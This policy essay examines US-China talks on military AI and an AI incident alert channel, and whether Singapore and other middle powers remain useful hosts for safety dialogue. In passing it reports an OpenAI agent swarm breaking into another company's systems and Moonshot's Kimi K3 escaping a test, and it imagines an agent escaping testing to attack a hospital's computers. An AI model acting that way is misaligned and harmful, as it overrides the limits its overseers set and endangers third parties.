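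The hour-long meeting also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards presented the agreement on military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements. The agreement extends a 2024 understanding that people should keep control over nuclear weapons, and it concerns armies, not AI companies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence. Neither account mentions testing rules or progress on the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua described one.

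Trump also used the Shenzhen gathering to oppose global AI regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. So these talks are unlikely to produce a common rule for developers soon.

### The missing companies and middle powers

Company leaders did not join the talks, though the German Marshall Fund noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were due to attend the state dinner for Xi in Washington. The dinner would give them access to Xi, but no part in deciding what counts as an incident or who reports it. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, identified the lack of private-sector involvement as a weakness of the proposed channel.

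American officials mostly brought up Chinese developers to complain about them. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their answers. China called the accusation groundless. After Shenzhen, Bessent described American companies' lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. American officials would find it awkward to invite the accused firms to discuss safety. Alibaba had been in Singapore with American developers four months before the accusation.

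No middle power appears in the published results of any of these meetings. Trump and Xi did not need neutral ground either. They met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but in 2026 they met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and they planned to meet next in Miami. Some Chinese experts wanted more countries to take part. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, though she was more concerned about developing countries than about Singapore or Canada.

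### Whether officials used the hosted research

The news reports of the talks and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mention neither the Singapore Consensus nor the International AI Safety Report. The best indirect evidence is an essay that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked foreign policy think tank, published on the day Trump's visit began. It cited the International AI Safety Report for the claims that general-purpose AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks is a global issue. The report, which Britain commissioned, had therefore reached people who help frame Chinese foreign policy.

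However, CICIR used the report for a general point that it could have found in many places. CICIR's essay also concluded that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance. The essay is evidence that middle powers can supply useful research, but also that a major Chinese think tank does not regard them as leaders.

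Incident reporting and model testing also appear in Singapore's list of research priorities, and Bucknall and colleagues considered standard forms for reporting incidents among the safest things for rivals to share. But Bessent didn't need Singapore to think of either. In July 2026 an OpenAI swarm broke into another company's systems, which is reason enough for an official to want a hotline. The American government also has its own testers at CAISI. It had withdrawn its support from the International AI Safety Report, so it had little reason to credit the report even if its officials read it.

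Beijing's own venues have used the hosted research more openly. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, including in their account of how models assist in cyberattacks. They also cite the Singapore Consensus, the Seoul Commitments and the IDAIS statement from London. Baidu and Tencent sent nobody to Singapore, but their staff are listed as contributors to a report that draws on the work done there. This is an example of the indirect route, although the citations show only that the writers knew these texts, and Zeng had worked on several of them himself.

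### The case that hosts have lost their purpose

Critics can argue that a neutral host matters less once presidents meet three times in a year and set up their own dialogue. A government that wants to know whether China will restrict open-weight models can ask the Chinese government, which has the authority to do so, while a host in Singapore can only ask a professor or an engineer.

Chinese companies also have less reason to travel. The latest AIIA Commitments include taking part in international dialogues on safety, which the companies can arguably do by contributing to a report with a Cambridge co-lead. Their leaders have signed IDAIS statements mostly at meetings in China. A British or Canadian expert who wants to influence Tencent might therefore achieve more by joining Zeng's next report than by inviting Tencent to London.

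This argument is convincing about access to Chinese companies but weaker about safety, because a Chinese organisation chooses the writers and decides which failures to discuss. It also depends on the official talks lasting and dealing with what developers do, which they have done little to address so far.

### What a host can still offer

Singapore's clearest advantage is that companies from both countries contribute to its texts. An example from the official talks shows why this could be useful. If an agent built on a Moonshot model broke out of a test and started to attack a hospital's computers in Ohio, Moonshot's engineers would probably find out before either government. To warn the hospital through the new channel, they would have to decide that the event was serious and tell officials in Beijing, who would tell officials in Washington. Each step would take time, and at each one somebody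 might decide the matter was too minor or embarrassing to pass on.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Engineers from both countries could agree on technical matters such as which events count, what details a warning should include and how fast it should arrive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need contact points, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. A Singapore workshop could easily do this work. The gap also extends beyond the United States and China. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found stable arrangements for sharing warnings across borders, or for rehearsing together, in only seven of the 24 countries they assessed.

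But nobody in Singapore has yet produced such a form for the two governments, and a private organiser could also produce one. FAR.AI brought Alibaba and OpenAI together in Seoul without any visible help from the South Korean government. A government host adds its own officials, who could hand a draft to their counterparts in Washington and Beijing.

Hosts also claim to provide continuity, which is worth having because relations between the two powers are fragile. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that political changes in Washington would test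 the improvement in relations. Hotlines have failed before, as in 1999, when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

Official AI talks stopped between May 2024 and May 2026, which provides some evidence on continuity. During that time, Singapore held its first exchange, and IDAIS met in Venice, Shanghai and London. However, no Chinese company contributed to the Singapore exchange, and the IDAIS meeting with the most Chinese company signatures in the period was the one in Shanghai. Middle-power governments kept academics from both countries in touch during the gap but did much less for companies.

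### How neutral the hosts can be

Singapore depends most on looking neutral, and China and the United States have both asked it to take part in their projects. China invited it to join WAICO. In December 2025, Singapore signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and its supply chains. In September 2026, Josephine Teo told Parliament that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no common position on either body. Singapore would consider China's invitation alongside its wider relations with China and others, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

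The answer kept both options open, which suits a host, but it will be harder to repeat. If Singapore declines, Chinese guests may see it as a member of the American group that rejected the Chinese one. If it joins, American officials may wonder how much its meetings serve Beijing and could discourage their own safety testers from attending. Belonging to both groups would be the most consistent choice for a host, provided neither power demands loyalty in return. The new chip limits could add to the strain, because data centres in Singapore that rent computing power to Chinese customers may have to apply them.

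The other hosts are less neutral to begin with. Britain tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together with the American government, so Moonshot may see Britain as an examiner working with its rivals' government. South Korea relies on the United States for its security and has acted against DeepSeek over privacy. Canada's prime minister has reportedly accepted that Washington could lead a coalition on AI safety. Chinese scientists still work with people in all three countries, so a host does not need perfect neutrality to attract academics. A company has more reason to care about a host's neutrality if it could lose sales or face sanctions because of what its engineer says.

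### What would settle the question

A failure of the official channel would be the best test of whether a middle-power host is still needed. Suppose the trade truce collapses, Beijing stops answering American messages about AI, and Singapore holds another exchange a few months later. If engineers from Alibaba and ByteDance still came and worked with American companies on how to report incidents, the host would have kept open a connection that the governments had cut. If only professors came, the result would be the same as in April 2025. If Beijing told everyone to stay home, that would show that the hosted dialogue depends on the official relationship it was meant to back up.

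Hosts could also deserve some credit if the channel succeeds. Officials will have to define an incident before they can report one. If they adopt categories from a text that company staff from both countries helped write in Singapore, the hosted work would have affected what developers must report. The wording and dates of the drafts would be public evidence of that influence, even if neither government acknowledged it.

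Beijing could make it harder for Singapore to show that it is still needed as a host by inviting OpenAI or Anthropic to contribute to China's next annual report. If an American developer accepted, and Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax stayed on the list, China would have a more complete group of companies than any middle power has assembled. Singapore would then have to show that companies speak more freely there, for example by getting Moonshot to explain to its American rivals how Kimi K3 got out of its test.
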